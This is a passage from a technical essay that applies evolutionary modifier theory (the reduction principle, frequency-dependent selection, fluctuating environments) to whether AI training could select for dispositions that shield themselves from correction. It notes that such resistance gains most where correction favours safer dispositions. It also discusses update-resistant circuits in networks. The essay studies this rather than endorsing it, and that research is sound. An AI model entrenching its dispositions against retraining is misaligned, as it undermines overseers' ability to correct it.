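One round with 1,000 residents shows why the stubborn line wins. After selection, 931 of them hold the better disposition and 69 the worse. Half of each group reconsider, and those who do choose the better disposition nine times in ten. About 47 people therefore abandon it and about 31 adopt it, a net loss of 16. Revision with this accuracy cannot improve a group in which more than 90% already hold the better disposition.

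Selection always brings a settled population to this point, where revision takes away exactly what selection adds each round. Better aim leaves revision with less to take away, and the advantage of a shield shrinks accordingly:

| Revisions that land on the better disposition | Mean fitness | Growth factor when reconsidering falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | Full shield on the better disposition | Full shield on the worse disposition |
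|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.825 | 1.110 | 1.212 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.911 | 1.054 | 1.098 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.983 | 1.010 | 1.017 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.80 |

The advantage of a shield on the better disposition falls to zero when aim is perfect, but it never becomes negative. This is true even if learning revises bad dispositions more often than good ones. Altenberg states the theorem with a separate rate of change for each type, and it holds as long as the modifier scales all these rates by the same factor.

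"Better" here means only that a disposition leaves more copies, and a teacher may use a different standard. In the first row of the table, nine in ten revisions produce the disposition that leaves fewer copies, perhaps because the teacher considers it kinder or safer. A full shield on the other disposition then gains 21% per round, so it could still spread even if it lowered fitness by up to 17%. Selection for resisting correction is therefore strongest where correction favors dispositions that leave fewer copies.

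The objection holds for populations that have not settled. Suppose half of the people in each line start with the worse disposition. After one round of selection and revision, the line that reconsiders half the time has a mean fitness of 0.946, while the stubborn line has 0.918. The stubborn line gains only after the populations have mostly settled.

### What a learner must copy or reinforce

In a trained program, the thing that multiplies and changes could be the whole program or a behaviour within it.

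Whole programs are the simpler case. Suppose developers copy a model many times, train the copies further, and start the next round from the copies that perform well. A disposition's fitness is the number of copies its holders contribute to the next round, and its revision rate is the chance that further training removes it. The shield must be part of what the developers copy.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulation of roughly this kind, in which each new agent receives its parent's policy with random noise added. In one set of runs, the researchers varied the amount of noise to see whether the agents would still learn to mine. Mining appeared in at least three of four runs at noise levels from 0.006 to about 0.079. The population died out at 0.003, where too little new behaviour arose, and at 0.3, where offspring differed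 too much from their parents.

These runs do not test the reduction principle, because the noise level was fixed and no agent could inherit a lower one. Even if noise levels were inherited, Karlin's theorem would not apply directly, because it concerns the probability of changes and this kind of noise governs their size. In 2013, Altenberg described variation in the size of changes as an open problem.

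Within a single model, behaviours compete for probability. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer almost always as Alice and refused B questions, even though the two sets of questions differed only in their labels. Training apparently changed which character answered without changing the characters themselves.

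This is selection with hardly any revision, and a shield gains nothing from selection alone. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) makes the point precise for GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper sorts answers into "reasoning modes", recurring ways of solving a problem, and derives an equation for the modes' probabilities that closely resembles the replicator equation. The equation has no term that turns one mode into another, and a mode with zero probability stays at zero. If the grading is better than chance, the probability of incorrect modes shrinks towards zero, and the load shrinks with it.

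A load lasts only if something keeps returning probability to inferior behaviours. Exploration can do this. In the version of Q-learning that Garrido-Merchán describes, a learner with a constant temperature never settles entirely on the best action. With payoffs of 1 and 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, it eventually chooses the better action 88% of the time and earns 0.976 on average, so the load is 0.024.

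But exploration in this model pulls all actions towards equal probability, so an action exempt from this pull would lose out while it was rare and could benefit only once it was common. A new shield inside such a learner would therefore face an obstacle that a new modifier in the genetic model does not, because the modifier gains from the start.

Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps to improve its score, adds another difficulty. The updates that could revise a disposition are also the ones that strengthen it when it earns reward, so a disposition that blunted every update would escape revision but also lose reinforcement. A bacterium, by contrast, can repair its DNA better without having fewer offspring. To gain as a modifier does, a disposition would have to let reinforcement through, or reinforcement and revision would have to come at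 different times, for example if one stage of training rewarded the disposition and a later stage tended to erase it.

Fitness may not be constant inside a network either. Barzdukas and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of their mixture, that when several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the most probability increases its lead. Being common is then an advantage in itself, which the reduction principle rules out by assuming constant selection.

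### Genes and learned goals compared

Biologists who write about AI have also compared genes directly with learned goals. One comparison treats genes as though they had preferences that an observer can infer from what they do. Genes have evolved machinery that corrects copying errors and keeps mutation rates low, so they apparently "prefer" not to mutate. The reason given is the reduction principle. Talk of preferences is a harmless figure of speech when applied to DNA, but it blurs the distinction between selection and foresight when applied to a learned goal.

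Another comparison is with meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than half of its carrier's eggs or sperm. The t haplotype, a cluster of genes in mice, poisons sperm that lack it. It spreads even though the sperm that carry it swim poorly. By analogy, a circuit in a neural network might persist because updates fail to rewrite it, whether or not it serves the purpose of the training. It might also gradually gain more protection.

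But drive and shielding raise the growth factor w(1 − v)/mean fitness in different ways. A driving gene gets more copies of itself into the next generation, which corresponds to a higher w, while a shield lowers v. Altenberg puts genes that modify this kind of biased inheritance in a separate class because their dynamics are so different. The t haplotype combines drive and shielding. Part of its chromosome is inverted, and the inversion acts as a shield by stopping recombination from breaking up the cluster. In his dissertation, Altenberg calculated that the indirect advantage of an inversion can be as large as the rate of recombination it prevents.

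The same comparison includes circuits that resist updates because disturbing them would make the network perform worse. This is ordinary selection for a useful part and requires no shield. An experimenter could distinguish these circuits from shielded ones by changing the task so that the circuit no longer helps. Training should then remove the circuit easily unless it is shielded.

Biologists also stress that recombination limits selfish genes, because it keeps reshuffling the genes they might ally with, and that gradient descent has no counterpart to recombination. The modifier theory suggests that this difference matters for general shields but much less for a disposition that shields only itself, because reshuffling could not separate that disposition from its shield.

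## Theory for selection that depends on how common each type is

In the calculations so far, every disposition had a fixed fitness. But a disposition's fitness often depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This selection is negative when a type does better if it is rare. Fishing at a reef, for example, brings in a good catch until most of the village fishes there. The selection is positive when a type does better if it is common, as with driving on the left, which is safe only where nearly everyone does it.

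Models of the reduction principle usually assume constant selection, as Heinrich-Mora and Feldman do, which excludes selection that depends on how common each type is. *Evolution of transmission modifiers under frequency-dependent selection and transmission* (Shen, Liberman and Feldman, 2020) describes the fate of modifiers as less well understood when selection is not constant. Altenberg had already extended the principle to frequency-dependent selection in 1984, for modifiers tightly linked to the traits they affect. Whether the principle holds under such selection depends on whether the population reaches an equilibrium.

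### Why a settled population is the easy case

At a stationary equilibrium the shares of the types are constant, so fitnesses that depend on those shares are constant too. A new modifier could change these fitnesses only by changing the shares, which it barely does when one individual in 10,000 carries it. Altenberg proved that if fitness varies continuously with the shares, frequency dependence makes no difference to whether a rare modifier invades. The equilibrium fitnesses go into the matrix D as constants, so Karlin's theorem applies as before. Liberman, Hilla Behar and Feldman showed in 2016 that the reduction principle for mutation also holds under frequency-dependent selection without cycles.

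Suppose a village has two habits, fishing at the reef and fishing offshore, and a fisher's fitness is the relative number of apprentices they train. Offshore fishers have a fitness of 1. Reef fishers have a fitness of 1.8 − p, where p is the share of the village that fishes at the reef, so they train more apprentices than offshore fishers until that share reaches 80%. One apprentice in twenty takes up the other habit instead of the teacher's.

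This revision keeps the reef below its natural share. The village settles with 69% at the reef, where fitness is 1.108, while mean fitness is 1.075. A new line of fishers whose apprentices switch only 1% of the time has a growth factor of 1.021, so it invades.

Once the line has taken over, 77% of the village fishes at the reef, and the extra crowding there has lowered mean fitness to 1.024. Faithful copying therefore spread even though it left villagers worse off on average. The load still fell, from 0.033 to 0.007. Altenberg based his conjecture about load on an example of frequency dependence in which lower load did not mean higher mean fitness.

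Positive frequency dependence fits the same scheme. In Britain, a shielded habit of driving on the left has the same advantage as an unshielded one, because other drivers respond only to which side of the road a person drives on. In France the habit has low fitness, and a shield cannot make up for that.

### When every type does equally well

If nobody in the village ever switched, the reef would fill to exactly 80%. Both habits would then have a fitness of 1, so there would be no load for faithful copying to reduce. Negative frequency dependence often leads to this neutral case, because any type that does better than the others becomes more common until it loses that advantage.

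A self-shielding disposition can bring a population to this point and then stop spreading. Suppose a perfectly shielded reef habit appears in the original village, where one apprentice in twenty switches. It starts with a growth factor of 1.031. As it spreads, the reef fills up, and the reef's advantage disappears when 80% of the village fishes there. At that point, 60% of the village are shielded reef fishers, 20% are unshielded reef fishers and 20% are offshore fishers. Under constant selection the shielded habit would have taken over, but here it coexists with fishers whose habits can still change.

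Altenberg calls such states "balanced mixtures". He explored one numerically in a model of migration between two places, each of which can hold a fixed proportion of the population. If migration leaves one place overfull, a type that migrates less can invade. So can a type whose migration fills each place to exactly its proportion, no matter how much it migrates. Two types can also persist together if each overfills a different place. For dispositions, this means that frequent revision is not a disadvantage if it moves people to where there is room.

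The theory is also less decisive when types have equal fitness, because the usual calculation gives a growth factor of exactly 1 and smaller effects determine the outcome. Altenberg set those cases aside. Shen and colleagues studied modifiers of mutation and of oblique cultural transmission, in which people learn from members of the older generation other than their parents. They developed models with frequency-dependent or cyclically fluctuating selection in which the reduction principle fails. In their models, whether a higher rate can evolve from an equilibrium with no change at all depends on the number of types.

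### A game that never settles

The reduction principle fails more severely when frequency dependence keeps each type's share changing. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, in which every type beats one rival and loses to another. Harvard Gazette's *Rules of evolution* (2014) describes a natural case in the side-blotched lizards of the American Southwest. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Yellow-throated males are much less aggressive and mate with those females while the orange males defend territory elsewhere. Blue-throated males guard small territories closely and keep the yellow males out, but have fewer mates than the orange males.

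Suppose that three dispositions called Rock, Paper and Scissors compete in a large population. In each round, an individual's fitness is 1 plus its average payoff from meeting random members of the population. The payoff is 0.2 for meeting a disposition that its own beats, -0.4 for meeting one that beats its own, and 0 for meeting its own.

The population could stay at one third of each type, where all three have the same fitness, but this balance is unstable because losses outweigh wins. A small departure from it doubles about every 14 rounds. Before long, nearly everyone has the same disposition, say Rock. Paper then grows by about 20% per round until it replaces Rock. Scissors replaces Paper in turn, and then Rock returns.

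If no disposition ever turned into another, these spells would keep lengthening. Scissors shrinks by 40% per round while Rock is common, and can later grow back by only 20% per round, so each spell lasts about 2.8 times as long as the one before. A spell of 20 rounds would be followed by one of 56 and then one of 157. Mathematicians call this kind of path a heteroclinic cycle.

A little revision stops the cycles from lengthening. If one copy in a thousand of each disposition turns into each of the other two, for a total revision rate of 0.002, no disposition falls much below 0.3% of the population, and the shares repeat about every 70 rounds.

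Now add a few holders of a Rock that cannot be revised. The table follows their share through one full turn.

| Most common disposition, for about 23 rounds | Effect on the share of unrevisable Rock |
|---|---|
| Scissors | grows about 30-fold |
| Rock | grows by about a fifth |
| Paper | shrinks by a factor of more than 3,000 |

Over each turn, the share falls to about one hundredth of its starting value. Unrevisable Paper and unrevisable Scissors do equally badly, so a modifier that stopped all change would fail even if its carriers included all three dispositions. The revisable residents maintain their share because some copies of the losing disposition change into the next winner just before it starts to spread.

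Swapping the payoffs, so that a win adds 0.4 and a loss subtracts only 0.2, reverses the result. Rock still loses to Paper and Paper to Scissors, but the swings shrink by about 2% per round. The population settles at one third of each, where all three dispositions are equally fit and a shield neither gains nor loses.

More revision can also stop the cycling. In the version where losses outweigh wins, the cycles die out once the revision rate exceeds about 3.3% per round. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) found the same contrast in a general form of the game, where high mutation rates lead to stable coexistence of all three types and low rates can produce lasting cycles.

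### How high the rate can go

The failure of an unrevisable line does not by itself show where the revision rate will end up. Allen and Rosenbloom (2012), in *Mutation Rate Evolution in Replicator Dynamics*, built a general method for predicting this. They assume that mutation rates change rarely compared with the traits under selection, so evolution can be treated as a series of contests between two strains with different rates. As restated by Mintz and Fu (2022) in *The Point of No Return*, their test for a population at equilibrium is equivalent to checking whether the new strain's growth factor is above 1 when the residents determine the fitnesses.

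The outcome depends on how the traits behave:

- At a mutation-selection equilibrium, lower rates can displace higher ones.
- On a heteroclinic cycle, strains that mutate succeed against strains that do not.
- Where selection alone keeps every trait in the population, zero and nonzero rates can coexist indefinitely, as in the fishing village.

Mintz and Fu also studied two-player games in a well-mixed population and found either no selection on the mutation rate or selection for a lower one. The results varied with the starting conditions and the payoffs. Frequency dependence alone is evidently no reason to expect more revision.

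*Frequency-dependent selection can lead to evolution of high mutation rates* (Rosenbloom and Allen, 2014) examines the cycling case further. The mutation rate converges to a high value that no other rate can displace, because a lineage with a lower rate too rarely produces the next winning type and one with a higher rate too often loses the winning type it has. Rosenbloom says in the Harvard Gazette that adding more strategies, including some that could never succeed, weakened the pressure for a higher rate but never removed it.

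Recombination lowers the stable mutation rate, because a line that rarely mutates can pick up the winning trait from one that mutates often. It also lets rates above and below the stable one coexist. Rosenbloom likens the carriers of high rates to explorers, whose discoveries the others adopt and preserve until the next winner emerges. Rosenbloom and Allen find that, even if most mutations are harmful, evolution favours some mutation if the winner's advantage exceeds the ratio of recombining to nonrecombining offspring. With one recombining offspring for every four nonrecombining ones, that advantage would have to be above 25%.

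Cycling reverses the usual benefit of linkage. A shield in a settled population gains most when nothing can separate it from the disposition it protects. When the population cycles, a separate modifier for faithful copying can survive by recombining with the disposition that selection favors next, but a disposition that shields only itself cannot, because it would have to become a different disposition.

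### Hosts and parasites

Interactions between two populations can also make the frequencies of their types cycle, even if each population has only two types. M’Gonigle, Shen and Otto (2009), in *Mutating away from your enemies*, modelled hosts and parasites of this kind. A parasite does well, and the host it meets does badly, if their types match. When one type of host becomes common, the matching parasite spreads, which favours the other type of host, and so on. In each species, a modifier sets the rate of mutation between the two types.

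The cycles grow when a quantity R is above 1. If G is the parasite's gain in fitness from a match, L the host's loss, and μₕ and μₚ the mutation rates of host and parasite, then

R² = (1 − 2μₕ)(1 − 2μₚ)(1 + G/2 − L/2) / [(1 + G/2)(1 − L/2)].

Stronger selection raises R, and mutation lowers it. For small cycles and modifiers of small effect, the paper derives the rate towards which a species evolves while the other's rate stays at μ′:

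μ* = μ′ + (½ − μ′)(√(b² + 2k) − b).

Here k measures the strength of selection and b adds the effect of recombination:

- k = c/(2 − c), where c = GL/(2 + G − L).
- b = k[1 + 1/(2(1 − r))] + r/(2(1 − r)), where r is the chance of sexual reproduction times the chance of recombination between the modifier and the selected gene.

Since the last bracket in the formula for μ* is positive, a species evolves towards a higher mutation rate than its opponent's. If a match makes a parasite ten times as fit (G = 9) and reduces a host's fitness by 90% (L = 0.9), and the parasites mutate at a rate of 0.002, the formula gives a rate of 0.26 for hosts without recombination. The hosts never reach this rate, because the cycles stop when their rate is about 0.20, and selection on the modifier then stops too. With the recombination rate r at its maximum of one half, the stable rate is 0.17, so the hosts reach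 it and the cycles continue.

When M'Gonigle and colleagues let the rates evolve in both species in simulations, each increase in one species favoured an increase in the other. In large populations, the rates rose until the cycles ended. In small populations, chance fluctuations in the shares of each type pushed the rates higher still.

Such high rates are less implausible for a disposition than for a single position in the DNA, but features of the host-parasite model favour them. Its main version ignores the harm that a higher mutation rate does to other genes, and including this harm lowers the stable rate. Adding more types also lowers it and makes cycling less common, whereas Rosenbloom's more robust result comes from a game that already cycles. M'Gonigle and colleagues knew of only one empirical study with data supporting true cycles between hosts and parasites, and those data had another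 possible explanation.

Greenspoon and M'Gonigle (2013), in *The evolution of mutation rate in an antagonistic coevolutionary model*, simulated hosts whose offspring encounter their mother's parasites before those of the wider population. The cycles shrink as more parasites pass from mother to offspring, and can stop altogether. This transmission helps rare but well-matched parasites become established, so the parasites respond too quickly for the hosts to stay ahead.

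Once the cycles end, they no longer favour mutation in parasites or hosts. A second effect favours faithful copying in parasites, because an unchanged parasite is well suited to its host's offspring. In hosts, however, this effect favours mutation, because a child that differs from its mother is more likely to escape her parasites. This benefit to hosts lasts only one generation, so recombination does little to weaken it.

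For most settings of the model, the stable mutation rate in hosts was 1, meaning that every offspring would differ from its parent. Evolution toward this rate slowed so much that hosts were usually still far from it after ten million generations. Dispositions would face a comparable situation if a swindler learned a merchant's habits and then moved on to the merchant's apprentices. Copying the merchant faithfully would then be dangerous even if the share of each habit in the wider market had stopped changing, because an apprentice's success would depend directly on differing from the merchant.

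### Does the competition settle or cycle?

The first step in applying these results to competing dispositions is to determine which does better against which. If one disposition does best whatever the others do, the competition will settle. Two dispositions in one population cannot cycle if their shares change gradually, because a share that rises through some value would later have to fall through it under the same conditions. A cycle then requires at least three dispositions, or a second population that responds to the first.

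A loop of wins and losses does not guarantee that the shares will keep cycling. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with larger wins, the swings die out. A more direct test is to disturb the shares and see whether the swings shrink. If they do, the next step is to compare how well the dispositions do once the population has settled. A shield against revision helps a disposition that does better than the others but is held by revision below the share it would otherwise reach, and it gives no advantage when all the dispositions do equally well.

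The answer can change if new dispositions keep arriving. *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?* simulated a population in which new types kept appearing with new payoffs, and found that a loop could become established when a new type arrived before the population had settled. Swings driven by an outside cause, such as the seasons, need a separate calculation even if the dispositions would otherwise settle.

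If the swings persist, whether a shielded disposition spreads depends on the product of its growth factors over a full cycle. Measuring over a shorter period can give the opposite answer. For example, someone who watched the rock-paper-scissors population only while Scissors was common would see unrevisable Rock multiply thirtyfold.

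## Theory for changing environments and unsteady shields

Weather, prices and laws change regardless of how common each disposition is. The reduction principle assumes that such changes do not affect fitness and that a modifier causes the same rate of revision in every generation. Either assumption can fail on its own, and either failure can make a shield lose.

### An environment that flips

Suppose farmers have one of two habits. Habit A suits a wet climate and habit a suits a dry one. The habit that suits the current climate has fitness 1, and the other has fitness 0.8. The climate flips every T rounds. In each round, an apprentice switches from the teacher's habit to the other with probability u. Apprentices also inherit the teacher's u, so lines of farmers with different values of u compete.

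To estimate how much a line grows over one period, follow the chains of descent from teacher to apprentice. Most later members of the line come from chains that had the right habit nearly all the time. Such a chain changes habit once, close to the flip, and copies faithfully in the other T − 1 rounds. The line's growth is therefore roughly proportional to u(1 − u)^(T−1), and its logarithm is

(T − 1) log(1 − u) + log u + constant.

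The constant depends on the strength of selection but not on u. The first term is the loss from needless changes between flips, and this loss grows with u. The second term is the benefit of having some farmers with the other habit when the climate flips. The sum is largest at u = 1/T, or 0.01 if the climate flips every 100 rounds.

The table gives the exact growth over 100 rounds, as a multiple of the growth at u = 0.01.

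| Revision rate u | Relative growth per 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 (average of wet and dry periods) |
| 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 |

The reduction principle still applies between flips. If a perfectly shielded A appears late in a wet period, in a population with u = 0.01, it gains just under 1% per round. When the climate turns dry, about 5% of the other farmers already have habit a, and they multiply, but the shielded line has no such farmers and cannot produce any. Its share of the population falls by a factor of about 170 million over the 100 dry rounds. The next wet period would raise the share only 29-fold, and in any real population the line would be extinct by then.

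In this example, u belongs to the whole line and stays with it when a farmer changes habit. With a self-shielding disposition, the shield is lost when a farmer changes habit. If the shield leaks a little, some apprentices switch to habit a and survive the dry period, which helps their descendants but not the shielded disposition. That disposition can return only if other farmers take it up again. A general readiness to reconsider, by contrast, can evolve towards 1/T because it is passed on with whichever habit a farmer has.

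The ecologist Egbert Leigh derived the rule in 1970 for asexual populations. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* explains it by dividing each period into two phases. Just after a flip, most of a lineage is badly adapted, and a high mutation rate quickly produces the type it needs. Later, most of the lineage is well adapted, and a low rate helps keep it that way. A rate of about 1/T balances the needs of the two phases.

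Farmers might also notice that the climate has changed. Suppose some of them reconsider each round, and 90% of those who do end up with the habit that suits the current climate. In a population that had settled permanently, the line that reconsidered least would win. If the climate flips every 100 rounds, the fastest-growing line is one in which about a sixth of the farmers reconsider each round. It also outgrows the best line with blind revision more than fourfold per period. Frequent revision is therefore worthwhile in a changing environment if it is accurate enough, but in a constant environment accuracy only makes revision less harmful.

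### When the simple rule fails

The rule of 1/T holds only when selection is similarly strong in both climates, and strong enough for the favoured habit to take over well before the next flip. Suppose that A's fitness in dry weather is 0.98 instead of 0.8, and that everything else stays the same. Over a full cycle of 200 rounds, a perfectly shielded line of A's shrinks to 13% of its size, and a line with u = 0.01 shrinks to 5%. The shielded line therefore grows by a factor of 2.8 relative to the other in each cycle. Keeping a habit that is excellent half the time and nearly as good as the alternative the rest of the time is better than repeatedly taking the losses that come with switching.

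Earlier models had mostly assumed that the environment alternated regularly between two states, with equal selection in each. *Evolution in changing environments* (Carja, Liberman and Feldman, 2014) extended these models to random and asymmetric selection and compared the stable rates of mutation, recombination and migration.

The rule also assumes that a line has some members with the other habit at the flip. A settled line of 20 farmers with u = 0.01 has only one on average, and may well have none. So while a new modifier is still rare, it can disappear at the first flip even if it has the ideal rate.

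*Evolutionarily Stable Mutation Rate in a Periodically Changing Environment* (Ishii, Matsuda and colleagues, 1989) analyzes weaker selection. With complete linkage, no other rate can displace the one that gives a line the fastest long-run growth. This rate is about 1.6/T if selection is so weak that neither type comes close to taking over between regular flips. The best rate therefore depends little on the strength of selection when the two environments mirror each other, but the advantage of having it becomes very small when selection is this weak.

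### Random timing

Real environments rarely change at regular intervals. Under strong selection, irregular timing has little effect on the best rate, because the logarithm of a line's growth adds up from one period to the next. When periods vary randomly in length, T in the formula becomes their average length. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* used random periods with average lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 generations.

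Chance matters more in small populations and when changes come quickly. In *Phenotype switching and mutations in random environments*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2012) studied a finite population of cells in a randomly changing environment. The cells switch between forms at rates set by their genes, regardless of the current environment. If environmental changes are as rare as mutations, the best switching rates resemble the rates at which the environment changes. If the changes are more frequent, the best genotype either favours the form suited to the more common environment as strongly as possible or switches as much as possible. A shield can therefore do well in a very unstable environment if it protects the disposition that is right more often.

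In the fastest environments, neither type has time to gain much ground before conditions change again. John Gillespie found in 1981 that random selection can push mutation rates either up or down. The direction depends on how the types' average fitnesses differ, how much fitness varies, and how long good and bad conditions last. Baumdicker, Huss and Pfaffelhuber (2019), in *Modifiers of mutation rate in selectively fluctuating environments*, analysed a case in which both types are equally fit on average. Their population is finite and has no recombination. Two lines with different mutation rates compete, and each starts with the mixture of types that its own mutations would maintain. If the line with the higher rate starts with a share x of the population, its chance of eventually taking over is approximately

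x + 4x(1 − x) × (σ²/γ) × r(1 − r)(θₕ − θₗ) / [(3 + 2θₗ)(3 + 2θₕ)].

Here σ is the strength of selection, γ is the rate at which the environment changes, and r is the chance that a mutation produces the first type rather than the second. θₕ and θₗ are the mutation rates of the two lines, measured relative to the pace of random drift. Without selection the chance would be x, so the line with the higher rate has an advantage.

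This advantage is tiny. If the lines start equal, r is one half, σ²/γ is 0.1, and the scaled rates are 1 and 0, the mutating line wins 50.2% of the time. A self-shielding disposition would do slightly worse than a non-mutating line with a mixture of types, because all its holders are of one type and suffer the same bad spells. The more general version of the formula gives the mutating line a 50.4% chance of beating such a disposition. In an environment like this, a shield would often spread or disappear by luck alone.

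### What mixing does to the best rate

Recombination usually lowers the best rate in a changing environment because members of a line that seldom changes can acquire the newly favoured type from their mates. The same reasoning applies when competition itself produces the cycles.

Most earlier studies of switching had compared the growth of separate populations and ignored recombination. Liberman, Van Cleve and Feldman (2011), in *On the evolution of mutation in changing environments*, included recombination in a model with a modifier gene and periodic changes in fitness. Their exact results, which cover every recombination rate when the two environments mirror each other, show that recombination reduces the stable rate of switching. Their numerical results suggest the same for unequal environments and random periods. More recombination also made it less likely that any rate above zero was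 stable.

Very strong selection is an exception. Ishii and colleagues found that the stable rate is then 1/T for any amount of recombination. If nearly all survivors of a flip have the same type, recombination has little variation to rearrange.

An environment can also keep moving in one direction. *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* simulates such environments in runs of 200 generations, varying the chance of recombination and the percentage of beneficial mutations. High mutation rates seldom evolved with sexual reproduction, even when the environment changed rapidly. But 200 generations is a short time for indirect selection, so these runs are better evidence of how slowly high rates would spread than of where the rates would finally settle.

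For dispositions, a general reluctance to revise may survive several changes of environment if people who never revise their own habits can pick up successful ones from people who do. Even then, a disposition that shields only itself cannot benefit.

### A shield that sometimes fails

Heinrich-Mora and Feldman consider a constant environment and an unsteady shield. They start from the familiar population of A and a, in which residents mutate at a constant rate u₁. Carriers of a new modifier, M2, mutate at a rate u₂ that varies at random from one generation to the next but is the same for all carriers within a generation.

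With complete linkage, the growth factor of the A's that carry M2 is still (1 − u₂)/(1 − u₁), but it now differs from round to round. These factors multiply over time, so their logarithms add. M2 therefore invades if and only if

average of log(1 − u₂) > log(1 − u₁).

Suppose that the residents' rate, u₁, is 0.05 and that M2 stops all change in 96% of rounds. In the other 4% the shield fails, and 90% of the A's turn into a. M2's average rate is then 0.036, which is lower than the residents' rate. But M2 is still lost, because its average of log(1 − u₂) is 0.04 × log 0.1, or −0.092, which is below the residents' log 0.95, or −0.051.

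In a typical stretch of 100 rounds, the line gains about 5% in each of the 96 good rounds but falls to roughly a tenth of its size in each of the 4 bad ones. This leaves it at 1.7% of its original size relative to the residents. The unsteady shield therefore does as badly as a constant revision rate of 0.088.

The average rate is misleading because it gives too much weight to unusual luck. Over 100 rounds in many separate populations, the M2 line would grow 4.3-fold on average, but in a typical population it would nearly disappear. Most of the average growth would come from the one population in 59 where the shield never failed and the line grew 169-fold.

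The calculation follows only the A's, so it also applies to a disposition that shields itself. Such a disposition has to avoid rare disasters more than frequent small losses. If each failure lets through a rate of 0.9, failures must be rarer than one round in 45 when the residents' rate is 0.05, and rarer than one round in 229 when it is 0.01. The order of failures does not affect the long-run result, because the rounds multiply to the same product in any order.

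However, the outcome depends heavily on whether the shields all fail at once. Suppose each holder's shield fails independently, so that 4% of holders are exposed in each round. In a large population, the line then loses 3.6% of its A's every round. Its growth factor is 0.964/0.95, or 1.015, so it spreads. A custom that breaks down in a few families each year can therefore outlast one that is equally secure on average but collapses everywhere under an occasional hostile government.

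More generally, variation over time always lowers the average of log(1 − u₂) for a given average rate. With complete linkage, an unsteady modifier that raises the average rate can therefore never invade, while one that lowers it may or may not. To succeed in this setting, a shield must lower the average rate by enough to offset the effect of variation.

### How large the effect is

Heinrich-Mora and Feldman checked their criterion by simulation. They started with residents at equilibrium with u₁ = 0.0488 and s = 0.2, introduced M2 at a frequency of one in 10,000, divided equally between A and a, and followed both genes for 5,000 generations without recombination. The mutation rate of M2 followed one of four distributions: uniform, beta, truncated log-normal or truncated gamma. They matched the mean and variance across these families where possible to see whether the shape of the distribution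 also mattered.

The outcomes closely followed the average of the logarithm. Distributions that sometimes produced very high rates made invasion harder than others with the same mean and variance. The effect was clearest for the beta distribution, which can put much of its variation close to a rate of 1. Under all four distributions, M2 declined when its average rate exceeded the residents'.

Moderate variation had little effect. In one comparison, the residents' rate was 0.0954 and the standard deviation of M2's rate was about 0.04. M2 could invade with an average rate as high as 0.0943 to 0.0945, depending on the distribution, so an average about 1% below the residents' rate was enough to make up for the variation. A somewhat variable shield should therefore behave much as the reduction principle predicts, unless it occasionally fails almost completely.

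Heinrich-Mora and Feldman speculate that this could help explain why mutation rates never reach zero. If mechanisms that lower the average rate also make it less steady, selection may stop favouring them before errors disappear. They think these conditions are most plausible in microbes that go through periods of stress, when many cells may mutate faster at the same time.

Unsteadiness can also help when the environment changes. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* considers cells that adjust their mutation rate to how fast they are growing. The response that works best in one environment is unlikely to suit the next. The paper proposes that random variation in this response, lasting several generations, helps the population keep adapting. Here the rates differ between cells, so the population always includes some with a more suitable response.

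### How recombination can rescue an unsteady modifier

Recombination only slows the spread or loss of a modifier when mutation rates are constant, but it can reverse it when the rate is unsteady. In the example of the shield that fails in 4% of rounds, M2 grows by roughly 0.2% per round instead of disappearing if it is a separate gene in a sexual population, with s = 0.2 and a recombination rate of one half.

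Right after a failure, about 92% of M2 carriers have type a. Without recombination, M2 can recover only through its few remaining carriers with A, which takes a long time. Recombination speeds up recovery by passing M2 to offspring that inherit A from the other parent. Three rounds after the failure, about three quarters of M2 carriers have A again, close to the share in the rest of the population.

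Recombination also has a drawback for M2, because it weakens the association that M2 forms with the fitter type during good rounds. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman therefore find that more recombination does not always help, and that the outcome can also depend on the strength of selection and on whether organisms carry one or two copies of each gene.

They illustrated this with a residents' rate of 0.05 and an average rate of 0.04 for M2. With s = 0.2 and nearly the largest variance possible, M2 failed under tight linkage. It began to invade at a recombination rate of about 0.46 in organisms with one copy of each gene and 0.49 in those with two. With weaker selection (s = 0.06) and a quarter of the largest possible variance, they reported a reversal at about 0.27. That figure is hard to reconcile with their criterion, which predicts that this modifier already invades with complete linkage because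 its average logarithm is −0.0485, against −0.0513 for the residents. Chance may account for the discrepancy, since each of their curves comes from a single random sequence of mutation rates. The reversal does not depend on this case, because the first example also shows it.

This cannot rescue a self-shielding disposition, because the disposition does not exist apart from the trait it protects. Complete linkage gives a steady shield its greatest advantage, but it leaves an unsteady shield fully exposed to its own failures.

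The same problem arises when the modifier affects recombination instead of mutation. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman (2026), in *Recombination Rate Modifiers under Stochastic Transmission*, modelled two genes under selection and a neutral third gene that changes the recombination rate between them. Individuals with two different variants of a selected gene are fitter than those with two copies of the same variant. Selection can keep certain combinations of the two genes' variants more common than expected by chance if the residents' recombination rate is below s²/4. With s = 0.2, that limit is 1%.

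If the new modifier causes a constant rate of recombination, it invades only when that rate is below the residents'. If the rate varies randomly between generations, the modifier can fail to invade even though it reduces recombination on average and selection on the other two genes never changes. Unlike in the mutation model with complete linkage, the order of good and bad generations matters, because each generation's recombination acts on the gene combinations left by earlier generations.

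### An optimal amount of noise

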